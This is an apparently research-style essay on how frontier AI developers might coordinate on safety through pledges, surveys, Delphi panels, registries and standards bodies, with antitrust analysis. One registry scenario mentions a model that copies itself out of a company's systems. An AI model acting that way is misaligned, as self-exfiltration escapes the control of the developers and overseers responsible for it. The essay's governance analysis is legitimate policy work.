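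Pledges can work much better if they take effect only when others approve them. In *Pledge-and-review in the laboratory*, Lippert and Tremewan (2021) had pairs of players decide how much of 12 units to contribute. Each player received 0.75 for every unit either of them contributed, so contributing increased the pair's total but left the giver worse off. Without pledges, contributions averaged 2.6 units and declined over 20 rounds. In another version, both players made a pledge, saw the other's pledge and could veto the two pledges. If neither did, the computer carried out both. Contributions averaged 5.5 units and did not decline over the 20 rounds, even though selfish players should have contributed no more than 2.

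The veto let people make a generous offer without risking exploitation. A conditional pledge, under which each developer would act only if certain rivals did the same, would offer similar protection, but only if developers could trust each other to keep their word. In the experiment, the computer ensured that players kept theirs. The experiment also had only two players, and agreement would presumably be harder to reach if any one of six companies could block it.

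### How far the two lessons carry over to developers

The experiments mostly support the idea that polls and pledges help people who already want to match each other's choices. The majority voters wanted to unite, and students who knew the threshold had good reason to contribute if the others did. When the threshold was uncertain, students made the same kinds of announcement and then ignored them. But some people respond to talk even when acting selfishly would earn them more. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that cooperative players kept cooperating for longer when group members could communicate how they felt about the game, but free riders did not change their behavior. Repeated signals might similarly keep willing developers cooperating without persuading unwilling ones to join.

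*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies the threshold experiments to AI. Mengesha argues that cooperation collapses when companies are unsure where a catastrophic threshold lies or what crossing it would do, because each then doubts that the others will act. Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers and other organisations would file plans for responding to particular dangers.

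Barrett and Dannenberg's results only partly support this. Uncertainty about the consequences did no harm in their game. When the threshold's location was uncertain, doubt about other players was only part of the problem, because a player who was sure that the other nine would give everything could still gain by keeping the expensive chips. A registry would be more useful in a stag hunt, where companies would act if they trusted one another. Mengesha also suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to follow its plan, and these could help even in a prisoner's dilemma.

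The students shared their uncertainty, since everyone in a group knew the range and knew that the others had been told it too. But AI experts disagree about where the danger begins, as the next section describes. A company that is confident the threshold is far off has little reason to pay for safeguards now, however many pledges its rivals make.

Developers could agree on a common capability threshold without resolving that disagreement, but it might not have the same effect as the known threshold in the laboratory. The students contributed because they would lose €15 if they fell short, not because they had agreed on a number. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that climate negotiators wanted science to determine their threshold because a politically chosen one would not have been credible. Governments adopted a limit of 2°C in 2009 but then pledged too little to meet it. A common threshold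 would give developers the same incentive the students had to stay on the safe side only if there were evidence that serious harm begins near it.

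## Surveys of AI developers, and what repeating them could achieve

When a survey describes safety practices in general terms, people who work at frontier developers support nearly all of them. In spring 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, sent 92 experts a list of 50 statements about what companies building very general AI should do. Fifty-one (55%) replied. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports that a majority agreed with all but one of the practices. Ninety-eight percent agreed that companies should assess risks before releasing a model, test it for dangerous capabilities and commission outside audits. According to *Coordinated Pausing*, 93% agreed that a company should pause development if it found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

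Twenty-five of the 51 respondents worked at AI companies. GovAI chose people for their expertise in AI safety and governance, so these weren't typical employees, and the researchers concede that they probably favoured experts they already knew. Many of the answers may also have come from one company. *New Survey* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues) lists 33 respondents by name, of whom 11 worked at Google DeepMind, one at Anthropic and none at OpenAI.

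Telling other developers before releasing a powerful model was the only practice without majority support, at about 42%. The table shows average ratings for the five least popular practices, and for pausing, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| Practice | All | AI company staff | Academics | Civil society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify other developers before release | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
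| Don't release a model far more capable than any existing one | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 (both groups) | 0.4 (both groups) |
| Let other developers' researchers scrutinise a model before release | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Notify people a model will harm | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Notify a government before release | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Pause if a model shows dangerous capabilities | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.9 (both groups) | 1.9 (both groups) |

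A company can commission an audit on its own, but the three least popular practices all concern how a company behaves towards its rivals, which is what a shared standard would have to govern. Still, nobody disagreed that companies should share information about security threats, so respondents weren't against all contact between rivals. The survey didn't ask for reasons, but respondents may have doubted that advance notice of a release was feasible, or thought it gave away too much.

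Company staff gave higher ratings on average (1.54) than people from civil society (1.36) or academia (1.16). The researchers call these differences statistically significant, but their test pooled the ratings for all 50 practices, so it counted each person many times. With 25 people in one group and 13 in each of the others, a few generous raters could account for much of the gap. No difference on any single practice was statistically significant.

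The researchers also suspect that abstract wording raised agreement. The statements didn't specify who would audit a model, how long the auditors would have or when audits should begin. Someone who wanted audits at once and someone who wanted them just before human-level AI arrives could both strongly agree.

Experts disagree much more about where safeguards should start. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) put 98 statements to a larger group in the autumn of 2024. Of the 379 people invited, 166 took part. This was hardly a survey of developers, because 268 of those invited came from the OECD's network of AI policy experts and the rest were AI researchers, many of them at universities.

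Participants generally agreed that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, that governments should be able to enforce them, and that neither companies nor governments should set them alone. Most thought that a company should disclose when a model crosses a threshold. They didn't agree on what else the company should do, how to justify a particular threshold, how many levels there should be, or how much weight to give to the computing power used in training. They agreed that companies might understate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds were a good tool, but Schuett and colleagues note that some participants volunteered doubts.

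Players in laboratory experiments kept their pledges only when they knew where the danger began. AI experts seem to agree that there should be a line but disagree about how to find it.

### An open letter read as a poll

The largest expression of opinion by developers' employees is *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July petition mentioned earlier. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". One can treat it as a single-question poll that records only yes answers.

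akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, a plain-text copy of the list made on the day of publication, counts 1,134 signers. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes estimates of how large a share of each company's staff had signed by that evening.

| Employer | Signers | Share of all signers | Share of the company's staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% | 3.3% |
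| Google, including DeepMind | 191 | 17% | 1.9% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% | – |
| All others | 18 | 2% | – |

The last column is rough because the staff numbers come from LinkedIn and include people who have nothing to do with research, and the Google figure seems to divide signers from anywhere in Google by the staff of DeepMind alone. Still, an Anthropic employee was probably several times as likely to sign as a Google employee. xAI was conspicuously missing, as thezvi points out. The number of signers kept rising for some days, and Willison later gave it as 1,324.

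About 96% of the staff at the three largest groups hadn't signed by that first evening, and nobody knows what they thought. Some presumably disagreed or hadn't heard of the statement, and some may have feared for their careers. Nearly a quarter of signers (267) chose to withhold their names and show only their employer, even though Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed openly.

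Seventy signers left comments, which show that they had endorsed quite different things. Luke Bennett of Anthropic thought there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Danny Sawyer of Google thought attempts at pacing could do more harm than good, and signed so that any attempt would at least be well planned. Dylan Moore of OpenAI wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. Grace Atwood of Anthropic took slowing down to mean moving more of the industry's capacity into safety work, not reducing the pace of research. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon need an indefinite ban.

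They also disagreed about how near the danger was. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while his colleague Elizabeth Edwards-Appell called the industry's goal "insane and suicidal" without international controls. Lauren Deason of Meta supported the statement but wanted much more clarity about what the ability to pace the frontier meant.

The statement's broad wording was deliberate, or at least helped it attract signatures. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the text doesn't call for a stop or a pause. thezvi, who supports the statement, calls part of its wording "maximally ambiguous on purpose" and thinks this was the right choice because it let people sign without sharing a view of the risks. The ambiguity also limits what a rival can learn from the signatures. An OpenAI manager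 who reads that 533 Anthropic employees signed can't tell how many of them would support delaying Anthropic's next model, or for how long.

The list did show people at each company that colleagues and competitors were worried too. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a smaller developer, signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner of Google thought coordination would become possible once people at the companies, and in China, saw that the others also wanted to slow down. He would be right if the main obstacle were each side's doubt that the others want to slow down, but signatures from employees can't show whether it is.

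### Nobody seems to have asked twice

No published survey appears to have repeated the same safety questions with the same group of frontier developers. The 2023 and 2024 surveys shared a lead researcher and a rating scale, but they used different statements and mostly different kinds of people. At least four of the Google DeepMind researchers GovAI named in 2023 also signed the 2026 statement, but agreeing that companies should pause a dangerous model differs from asking Washington for tools to pace an industry.

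The closest thing to a series of developer surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, it surveyed people who publish at leading machine-learning conferences, repeating some of its questions. Most of these people don't work at frontier developers, and the questions mainly concern when AI will reach various milestones and how it might turn out. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* reports that 73% of respondents in the 2023 edition expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled biological weapons. Researchers can express that concern in survey after survey without saying which safeguards their employers should adopt.

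We can therefore only infer how repeated questioning would affect developers' answers, mostly from a technique that other fields have used for decades.

### The Delphi method

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s to collect expert judgments on military questions without a meeting, where senior or talkative people tend to prevail. The method usually has five steps.

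1. An organiser picks a panel of experts, who don't learn who gave which answer.
2. Each expert answers the questions alone, often with reasons.
3. The organiser sends everyone a summary, typically the median answer, the spread and some of the arguments, particularly from people with extreme answers.
4. Each expert answers again and may revise or stand firm.
5. The organiser repeats the process until the answers stop changing, then reports the final median and the remaining disagreement.

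Suppose five developers are asked how many weeks an outside laboratory should have to test a model before release, and they answer 2, 3, 4, 8 and 12. The median is 4. If each developer then moves halfway towards the median, the answers become 3, 3.5, 4, 6 and 8, and the gap between the highest and lowest falls from ten weeks to five. After two more such rounds, the gap is 1.25 weeks. The answers are now close together, but the median is still 4, and the developers may have learned nothing about how long a good test takes.

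Convergence alone therefore can't show whether people are learning. To test that, researchers ask questions with known answers and check whether the panel's answers become more accurate. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed such studies in 1999. Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of people's separate answers in 12 studies and less accurate in two, with two ties. They were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and less accurate in one, with two ties. So panels usually learn something, at least on the forecasting and general-knowledge tasks that researchers can score. A common explanation is that people who know less move further towards the median than people who know more, which shifts the median towards the correct answer.

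There is also good evidence of conformity. Around 1970, Frederick Cyphert and Walter Gant ran a Delphi study on what a school of education should aim for. They told participants that the panel had rated one goal highly, though the panel had rated it below average. In the later round, participants rated that goal well above average. The study asked about priorities, as a survey of developers would, so there was no factual answer that could have shown participants they were wrong.

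Conformity makes forecasts less reliable, but it can be harmless when developers only need to agree on a convention. If they are choosing the layout of an incident report, it doesn't matter whether they move to the median because they find the reasons convincing or because everyone else is there. The same process is risky when a panel is estimating the capability level at which a model becomes dangerous. Five companies could settle on a number because it was in the middle of their first guesses, then mistake their agreement for evidence that the number is safe.

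To help distinguish learning from conformity, an organiser could send some participants only the numbers and others only the arguments. If answers change just as much without the arguments, persuasion explains little of the change. The organiser could also include questions that will soon have answers, such as whether a named model will pass a named test by June, and check whether participants who changed their answers became more accurate.

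Delphi panels usually consist of experts who have little to gain from a particular result. A developer affected by the final number has a reason to misstate its view. Suppose a standards body set the testing period at the average of the five answers, which is 5.8 weeks. The company that wants 12 weeks could answer 20 and raise the average to 7.4. If the body used the median instead, the exaggeration would change nothing, because the middle answer would still be 4. This protection holds if there is one number to choose, each company prefers results closer to its own ideal, and the answers are final. In an early round, an exaggerated answer can still help the company by influencing what others say next.

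### Designing a survey worth repeating

A survey of developers could go to employees or to companies. Employees know much about how their company behaves, and thousands of them could take part, but they don't decide when to release a model. Companies make that decision, so their answers are more likely to go through lawyers and press officers. It would make sense to survey both, and to ask employees for a prediction as well as a preference: "If your next model crossed this threshold two weeks before its planned release, would the company delay it?" If the company officially answers yes and most of its safety staff expect otherwise, rivals would learn that the staff doubt the company's commitment, which they couldn't learn from a published policy or an open letter.

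The wording of the question matters at least as much. Everyone can easily say yes to "Do you favour this safeguard?", since wishing that the whole industry would be careful commits them to nothing. It is more useful to ask each developer how many of the others would have to adopt the safeguard before it would do so too. Suppose six companies answer as follows.

| Company | Others needed before it would adopt |
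|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 1 |
| C | 2 |
| D | 3 |
| E | 3 |
| F | It wouldn't adopt whatever the others did |

All six might truthfully say that they favour the safeguard as a rule for the industry. None will go first, so an observer would see no movement and might conclude that agreement was hopeless. But if A to E adopted it together, each would be joined by four others, more than any of them said it needed. The survey would have revealed a workable group that the companies couldn't identify on their own. If D and E had each said that they needed all five others, the largest workable group would be only A, B and C.

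The conditional question, whether a company would hold back if it were sure the others would, also helps to tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. Asking "what do you favour?" doesn't help, because a company in either situation would like its rivals to hold back.

Aumann's objection still applies, because F could answer "1" to draw in the other five and then ignore its own answer. Repetition can weaken the objection if some of the conditions come true between rounds. An organiser could ask in January, "If two rivals publish complete outside audits by June, will you publish one by September?" By October everyone would know whether the rivals had published and whether the company had done the same. This wouldn't work for questions about distant catastrophes, because the condition may never arise, or only once.

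The main use of repeating the surveys would be to build a record of both what each company said it would do and what it did.

Such a record requires naming the companies, which discourages candour. Full anonymity, however, hides who refused. If the organiser announces that five of six companies would adopt a safeguard on condition that the others did, each of the five knows that one company refused but not which. That may be enough for adopting a common report format, but for a delay it matters a great deal whether the company that refused is a small laboratory or the market leader. One compromise is to keep the answers secret unless enough companies say yes to make a workable group, and then to publish all the names in that group at once. Willing companies would risk little by answering, and publication would create the common knowledge they need to act. The secrecy would still be imperfect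 with so few companies, because a willing company that hears nothing learns that too many others refused.

Employees need stronger protection because their employer can dismiss them. That protection is also easier to provide, because a total such as 140 out of 200 doesn't identify anyone. The organiser would have to avoid breaking the figures down by team and job title, though, because a company may have only one person who leads biological testing.

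Non-response is likely to distort either version. In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 people who replied supported outside audits. If all 41 who didn't reply were opposed, support among the 92 would have been 54% rather than 98%. That is an extreme assumption, but a company opposed to audits may well be less likely to answer a survey about them. With only six companies, one missing reply can make the result useless, because the company that didn't answer may be the one the others are worried about. It would be safest to count a missing reply as a refusal and to announce this beforehand.

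People also drop out over time. Suppose 60 of 100 employees support a safeguard in the first round and nobody changes their mind. If 50 supporters but only 20 of the other 40 still answer in the third round, support appears to have risen from 60% to 71%. To avoid being misled, an organiser can compare only the people who answered every round and keep the wording of the core questions the same.

The organiser could also test whether such a survey changes anything. Six companies are too few to split into two groups, but the organiser could split the practices instead. It could ask about 20 minor ones, such as the format of a test report or the notice given to outside testers, and share the answers among the companies for only ten, chosen at random. If the companies had adopted noticeably more of those ten than of the other ten a year later, seeing the answers probably helped. A positive result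 would show only that a survey can help companies agree on minor practices, which experiments with polls already suggest is possible among people who want to match each other's choices.

### A registry and a pledge

Two proposals from 2026 try to give statements of this kind a practical effect. One is the Scenario Response Registry, proposed by Mengesha, whose use of the threshold experiments was discussed in the previous section. The other is *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum where many people concerned about AI risk write.

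Under Mengesha's proposal, an independent panel with rotating members would write a library of scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's systems but can't improve itself further. Developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would then do and what resources they had set aside. A public authority would compare the plans, point out gaps and conflicts, and update the scenarios after drills and real incidents. A company would risk the bond mentioned earlier, but it could also earn lighter regulation, access to public computing power or government contracts by filing a better plan.

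The LessWrong post proposes a plan for individual researchers. The first stage is a survey of employees at frontier developers on whether they would sign any version of a conditional pledge and, if not, what would stop them. In the second stage, each signer would promise to stop work on AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees from each frontier developer signed too. They could do this by taking leave, walking out or insisting on working only on safety. A website would show a running total for each company without naming it, and would publish the signers' names only once every company had reached N.

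| | Scenario Response Registry | Conditional pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the statement | Companies and public bodies | Individual researchers |
| What it depends on | An event, such as an escaped model | Enough others signing |
| Who can see it | The authority and other participants, with limits | Everyone sees totals; names stay secret at first |
| What makes it costly | Possible loss of a bond or of benefits | Possible loss of pay, job or visa |
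| Main weakness | Plans that nobody means to carry out | The least willing company decides |

The registry would ask companies about specific acts, which is the more useful kind of question for an emergency, but it is less suited to agreeing on a standard before anything goes wrong. A developer would state what it would do if a model escaped, but not necessarily what it would do if three rivals adopted a stricter test. The authority could add scenarios of that sort. Mengesha admits that organisations may file detailed responses they can't or won't carry out, and that companies resist fixed triggers because vagueness preserves their bargaining power. The smallest version of the registry, with willing participants and regular exercises but no bonds or rewards, would leave the incentive to stay vague in place.

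The pledge protects signers well until it takes effect, because nobody has to stop work alone and employers don't learn who is involved. But every company must reach N, so the outcome depends on the company with the fewest volunteers. The post provisionally lists seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A statement that required very little of its signers attracted 62 people at Meta on its first day, but at most 18 from all companies outside the largest four combined. Even that statement would have failed to reach an N of 50 at every company, and giving up several months' work is a far greater sacrifice than signing it. One commenter on the post argued that the less careful companies were only two to five months behind, so a long stoppage without xAI's staff would achieve little.

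Signers could also withdraw. The post allows this because people's circumstances change, but the total would be most likely to fall just as it neared the trigger and the promise began to look real. The post also offers no full solution for checking that a signer works at a frontier developer without alerting the employer. Foreign researchers in the United States face a visa risk as well, since those who lose their jobs may have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

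The survey stage could be worth running by itself, because it would ask researchers what they would do under stated conditions and what prevents them, which none of the surveys so far has done. The post suggests that even a failed pledge would be evidence that one shouldn't rely on the industry to regulate itself. That inference is shakier, because a researcher who favours strict rules might still refuse to pledge for fear of deportation.

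### What rivals may lawfully tell each other

Both proposals, and any survey of companies, involve competitors disclosing what they intend to do, which raises antitrust concerns. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, without considering their benefits. They judge most others, including many joint technical standards, by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The European Union's rules are broadly similar but also cover coordination that falls short of an agreement.

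Companies can legally watch each other and independently do the same thing. If Anthropic publishes a safeguard and OpenAI copies it, neither has broken the law. The legal risk rises when they exchange plans, because a court may infer an agreement from the exchange and what the companies did afterward.

Public announcements can also carry antitrust risk. In 2004 the head of Valassis, one of only two American publishers of a type of newspaper coupon booklet, told investors on a call that his company would stop pursuing its rival's customers if the rival did the same. The Federal Trade Commission treated this as an invitation to collude, and Valassis settled in 2006. A chief executive who publicly offered to delay a model if a named competitor delayed its own would also be making a non-binding, conditional, public statement, although for a different purpose.

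A good purpose may not be a sufficient defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from cheap and dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. Developers who agreed to delay releases because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. They would have a stronger defence if they could show that a joint test made their products better or gave customers information they couldn't otherwise get.

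American regulators once told health care providers that they wouldn't normally challenge a survey of prices or costs if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined at least five providers, none accounting for more than a quarter of it. The agencies withdrew this guidance in 2023, but it still shows what reassures them. Almost all of its conditions would make a survey of frontier developers less useful for coordination. A company can't learn from old, pooled data what a particular rival will do next, and the largest of six developers could easily account for more than a quarter of the total.

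Asking the government to act is much safer, since American courts generally protect competitors who petition it together. *Pacing the Frontier* makes this kind of request, though legal safety may not be why the signers chose it.

The signers disagreed about how much companies could do without the government. Stephanie Chan of Google listed antitrust rules among the obstacles to coordination, and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, expected a coordinated slowdown to raise "a host of" antitrust issues. Schulman wanted laboratories to start designing mechanisms voluntarily before the government became involved. Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought coordination among American companies was feasible and "could potentially be straightforward", and worried more about China.

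Whether AI developers need a legal waiver depends largely on what they want to coordinate. They can probably agree on report formats, test methods and the exchange of security warnings under existing law, if they don't discuss prices or product plans. A 2004 statute also limits the damages that a standards body faces if it notifies the authorities of its work, but it doesn't protect the companies that take part. A joint promise to hold back models is legally riskier because it restricts what customers can buy, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses even if the current government approves.

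Companies can reduce that risk by asking the Justice Department for a letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, though the letter doesn't bind private plaintiffs. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power during the Covid-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Congress could also write a narrower exemption for AI safety. If it required the safeguards directly, companies wouldn't need to agree on them.

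An antitrust waiver would let developers ask one another the conditional question openly, using names. It wouldn't give them a reason to answer honestly, and it could protect agreements to keep safeguards weak or hold back a smaller competitor. Exempting only agreements that are published and made with a regulator present would reduce that danger. It would also make it harder for a company that didn't want to coordinate to use antitrust law as an excuse.

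## How commercial interests shape agreement in technical standards bodies

Companies in technical standards bodies have spent decades negotiating common rules that usually nobody can force them to follow. Unlike most laboratory subjects, they often have a lot of money at stake. Farrell and Simcoe (2011), in *Four Paths to Compatibility*, put the number of these bodies in the hundreds. Most of the research concerns compatibility standards, such as thread sizes for nuts and bolts or the protocols that connect computers to the internet, which let products work together.

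### How a committee reaches agreement

Members of a standards committee submit proposals, argue about them, revise them and endorse one when it has enough support, which generally means a large majority rather than unanimity. Many committees must also respond to every objection made in good faith. The endorsement is only a recommendation. Most standards bodies can't force anyone to adopt the standard, so they rely on persuasion and on each company's wish to use what the others use.

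The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, has an unusually open process. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe, 2010), a manuscript of an article published in 2012, describes how it works. Engineers form a working group around a problem, and anyone may post a draft solution. The group discusses drafts by email and at three meetings a year. A draft expires if its authors don't revise it within six months. The chair judges when the group has reached "rough consensus", which the IETF doesn't formally define but which implies support from well over 51% of active participants. Members then get a last chance to comment. Finally, a steering group reviews the draft and asks the whole organisation for comments before publishing it.

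At meetings, chairs often gauge support by asking those in favour of an option to hum, then those against, and comparing the volume. Humming commits nobody to anything, and it is hard to tell who hummed. If there is loud opposition, the chair can ask what the objections are, let the group change the draft and call for another hum. The chair then takes the apparent decision to the email list, where people who missed the meeting can object.

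Humming is a non-binding signal built into a procedure, and it is useful partly because participants can revise the proposal between rounds. In Simcoe's data, drafts that became standards went through 7.6 revisions on average. Asking AI developers the same question every quarter would leave out this revision. Humming works best when people mainly want a network that functions, since someone whose employer sells one of the options has a reason to hum for it regardless of its merits.

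### Committees and markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares ways for two firms to settle on a standard when each prefers its own but would rather adopt the other's than be incompatible, a situation known as a battle of the sexes. In a committee, the firms talk before either makes an irrevocable choice. Each can insist or concede, and if both insist, they meet again. This is a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out hoping the other will give in. In the market, the firms don't talk, but either can commit to its own standard, for instance by building products around it, and the other can then follow. If both commit at once, they are stuck with incompatible products.

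In the evaluation-suite game, the developer whose suite wins gets 3 and the other gets 2, but both get 0 if they don't match. Suppose each developer loses 0.05 for every month without a decision, and they toss a coin if both concede at the same meeting. The two methods compare as follows in the balanced solution.

| | Committee | Market |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ending up with the same suite | 100% | 78% |
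| Average delay | 9.5 months | 0.7 months |
| Expected payoff to each, after the cost of delay | 2.02 | 1.91 |

In the committee, each developer has only about a 5% chance of conceding at any meeting, because it loses little by waiting another month compared with what it gains by winning, but they eventually agree. In the market, each has about a 36% chance of committing in any month, so they settle the matter quickly, but 22% of the time they both commit at the same time. The committee does slightly better even after accounting for the delay, as Farrell and Saloner also found in their model.

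The delay grows with the value of winning. If the winner got 4 instead of 3, the average delay would roughly double to 19.5 months, but each developer's expected payoff would still be about 2.02 because the longer wait would cancel out the extra prize.

Farrell and Saloner also considered a mixed system in which the firms negotiate but either may commit to a standard without the other's agreement. In their model, this worked better than a committee alone. A firm that commits can end a deadlock, because its rival then does better to follow than to keep arguing. Negotiating also gives the firms a chance to agree before both commit to different standards. The more they value a shared standard relative to getting their own way, the more the mixed system resembles a committee.

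The IETF's informal motto, "rough consensus and running code", reflects a similar idea. Engineers build and test a technology while the committee is still discussing it, but they are supposed to reach rough agreement before putting it into general use. An AI developer could use a test on its own models and publish the method while negotiations continue. This would give its rivals something definite to follow, much as the single speaker did in the battle of the sexes experiment. However, a company can replace a test more easily than a production line, so its rivals may not believe it is committed to the test.

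A neutral third party can also break a deadlock by imposing a standard. In a model that Farrell and Simcoe report on, this often works better than leaving the companies on a committee to fight a war of attrition, even when the third party knows little about the technology. A government agency might therefore be useful to AI developers before it has as much technical expertise as they do, at least for choosing among tests that are all reasonably good.

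### What commercial stakes did to internet standards

If standards committees work like wars of attrition, they should slow down as the commercial stakes rise. Simcoe tested this on the IETF, whose early members were mostly academics and government researchers. About half the participants came from private organisations in 1993, and more than 80% did by 2001. Some brought commercial disputes with them. For example, Microsoft and AOL both submitted proposals to an instant messaging working group while they were fighting over that market.

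In Simcoe's model, some delay is useful because a technology can improve while a committee discusses it. Delay becomes excessive when some companies gain more than others from the choice of standard and the winners can't easily compensate the losers. Cash payments are one way to compensate them, but standards bodies tend to avoid such payments, often because of antitrust concerns.

Simcoe studied 2,601 drafts that people submitted to working groups between 1993 and 2003 and revised at least once. He measured commercial interest in each group by the share of organisations on its email list with a .com or .net address, which he called the "suit-to-beard" ratio. But commercial groups might have been slower just because their technical problems were harder, so he needed a comparison.

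The IETF also publishes documents without endorsing them, such as experimental ideas and advice on using a standard. They go through the same publication process, often in the same working group, but companies have little reason to block them. Simcoe used these documents to estimate how long standards would have taken to publish without commercial disputes.

Standards took 774 days on average, and unendorsed documents took 595. That gap may exist simply because standards are more complicated, so the more important finding is that it widened as more companies took part. Each additional percentage point of private-sector participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, compared with an unendorsed document. Participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of roughly eight months.

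The estimated delay fell to 5.4 days per point, or about five months over a 30-point rise, when Simcoe compared documents from the same working group. It rose to 12.3 days per point, or about twelve months over the same rise, when he allowed for the possibility that authors avoid a fight by giving up on endorsement. One naming protocol went through 48 revisions as a proposed standard before the IETF published it for information only. The effect was larger for new applications than for the older protocols underneath them, as one would expect if companies were protecting new products. The evidence is fairly strong for a study in which companies chose which groups to join, though it comes from a single organisation.

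Frontier developers resemble the later, commercial IETF more than the early one. A test that determines which models need expensive safeguards would give them much to disagree about, and a process that took two years could easily outlast the models it was meant to cover. Although commercial conflict slowed agreement, the IETF still produced standards throughout the period, and 36% of the drafts in Simcoe's sample expired.

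Simcoe also found that the extra delay for standards was about five months longer when an author came from a university or non-profit organisation. He suggests that such authors have less to offer in a compromise, since they can't trade patents or promise support on another committee. The estimate was smaller and not statistically significant when he compared documents from the same working group. Still, it is a reason not to assume that companies will support an outside laboratory's test just because it is neutral. They may want something in return for giving up their own tests.

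AI developers could also publish rival tests without endorsing any of them, as the IETF does with experimental ideas. They could run several tests on the same models and compare the results before deciding which to adopt. This wouldn't produce a shared standard by itself, but it would give negotiators more evidence than each company's account of its own method.

### When companies would rather be different

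All of this assumes that companies want to adopt the same standard. In 1997, manufacturers introduced two incompatible types of modem that could receive data over an ordinary telephone line at up to 56 kilobits per second. Customers could reach that speed only if their internet provider had equipment of the same type. Providers split between the two types, although many people in the industry had expected them to settle on one.

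Augereau, Greenstein and Rysman (2006), in *Coordination versus Differentiation in a Standards War*, found that internet providers were less likely to choose a modem technology if more of their competitors had adopted it. They suggest that providers may have wanted to differ from their rivals. Customers with one type of modem would lose speed by moving to a provider that supported only the other, so local rivals that chose different types could compete less fiercely for the same customers.

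The dispute ended in 1998, when the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, approved a compromise that combined elements of both systems. Farrell and Simcoe cite evidence that the conflict had delayed consumer adoption. *Coordination costs and standard setting* argues that the usual model of a standards war is misleading in this case, and examines how market events and the negotiations affected each other.

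AI developers may also have reasons to avoid a common safety standard. If two companies report their safety results on different tests, customers and journalists can't easily see which model did worse. A company that expects to look bad in a direct comparison could support a common standard in principle but find fault with every draft. Its public statements would look the same as those of a company that wants a common test but prefers its own. Rivals could try to tell the two apart by asking each company which existing outside test it would accept today.

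### Choosing a friendly forum

Companies can also choose which body to ask for approval. *A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) analyses this choice. A strict body is more likely than a lenient one to reject a proposal, but its approval persuades more people to adopt the proposal.

Suppose a strict body would approve a company's standard 40% of the time, and 90% of users would adopt it after approval. A lenient body would approve it 90% of the time, but only 30% of users would then adopt it. Expected adoption is 36% through the strict body and 27% through the lenient one, so the company chooses the strict body. But if users already liked the standard and 70% would adopt it after lenient approval, the company would choose the lenient body. Expected adoption there would be 63%, compared with at most 40% through the strict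 body, even if every user adopted the standard after approval.

In Lerner and Tirole's model, sponsors of more attractive standards choose friendlier bodies and make fewer concessions to users. Chiao, Lerner and Tirole (2005), in *The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations*, found evidence consistent with this. Better standards tended to go to bodies friendlier to sponsors, which demanded fewer concessions. A sponsor's choice of a lenient body therefore does not always mean that its standard is weak.

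This is less reassuring for AI safety because, in the model, the users who decide whether to adopt a standard are also the ones who benefit from its quality. But if an AI developer's safeguards fail, much of the harm may fall on people who never chose to use its AI. A respected developer could satisfy its customers with approval from a lenient body and leave everyone else exposed. The self-regulatory body that some AI companies are planning would carry this risk if those companies control its rules.

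A single dominant body makes forum shopping harder. The IETF has few competitors, and its steering group must approve new working groups, partly to prevent forum shopping within the organisation. By contrast, the companies behind Blu-ray and HD DVD set up separate forums to promote their formats. If frontier developers formed rival safety bodies, each developer could claim to follow an industry standard even though the industry had no shared standard.

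### Why a safety standard doesn't enforce itself

A company usually has good reason to follow a compatibility standard once most people use it, even without any threat of punishment. If it sold a router that couldn't exchange data with other equipment, customers would notice at once and buy a different one. A standards body's recommendation can therefore change an entire industry even if the body has no power to enforce it.

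A company can often gain by breaking a safety standard. Suppose every frontier developer agrees to protect its models against theft, and one quietly spends less on security than it promised. Its model still answers customers' questions just as well, and the company may be able to charge less for it. The more its rivals spend on security, the more it can undercut them. If a criminal group steals the model, many of the victims will be people who have never done business with the company.

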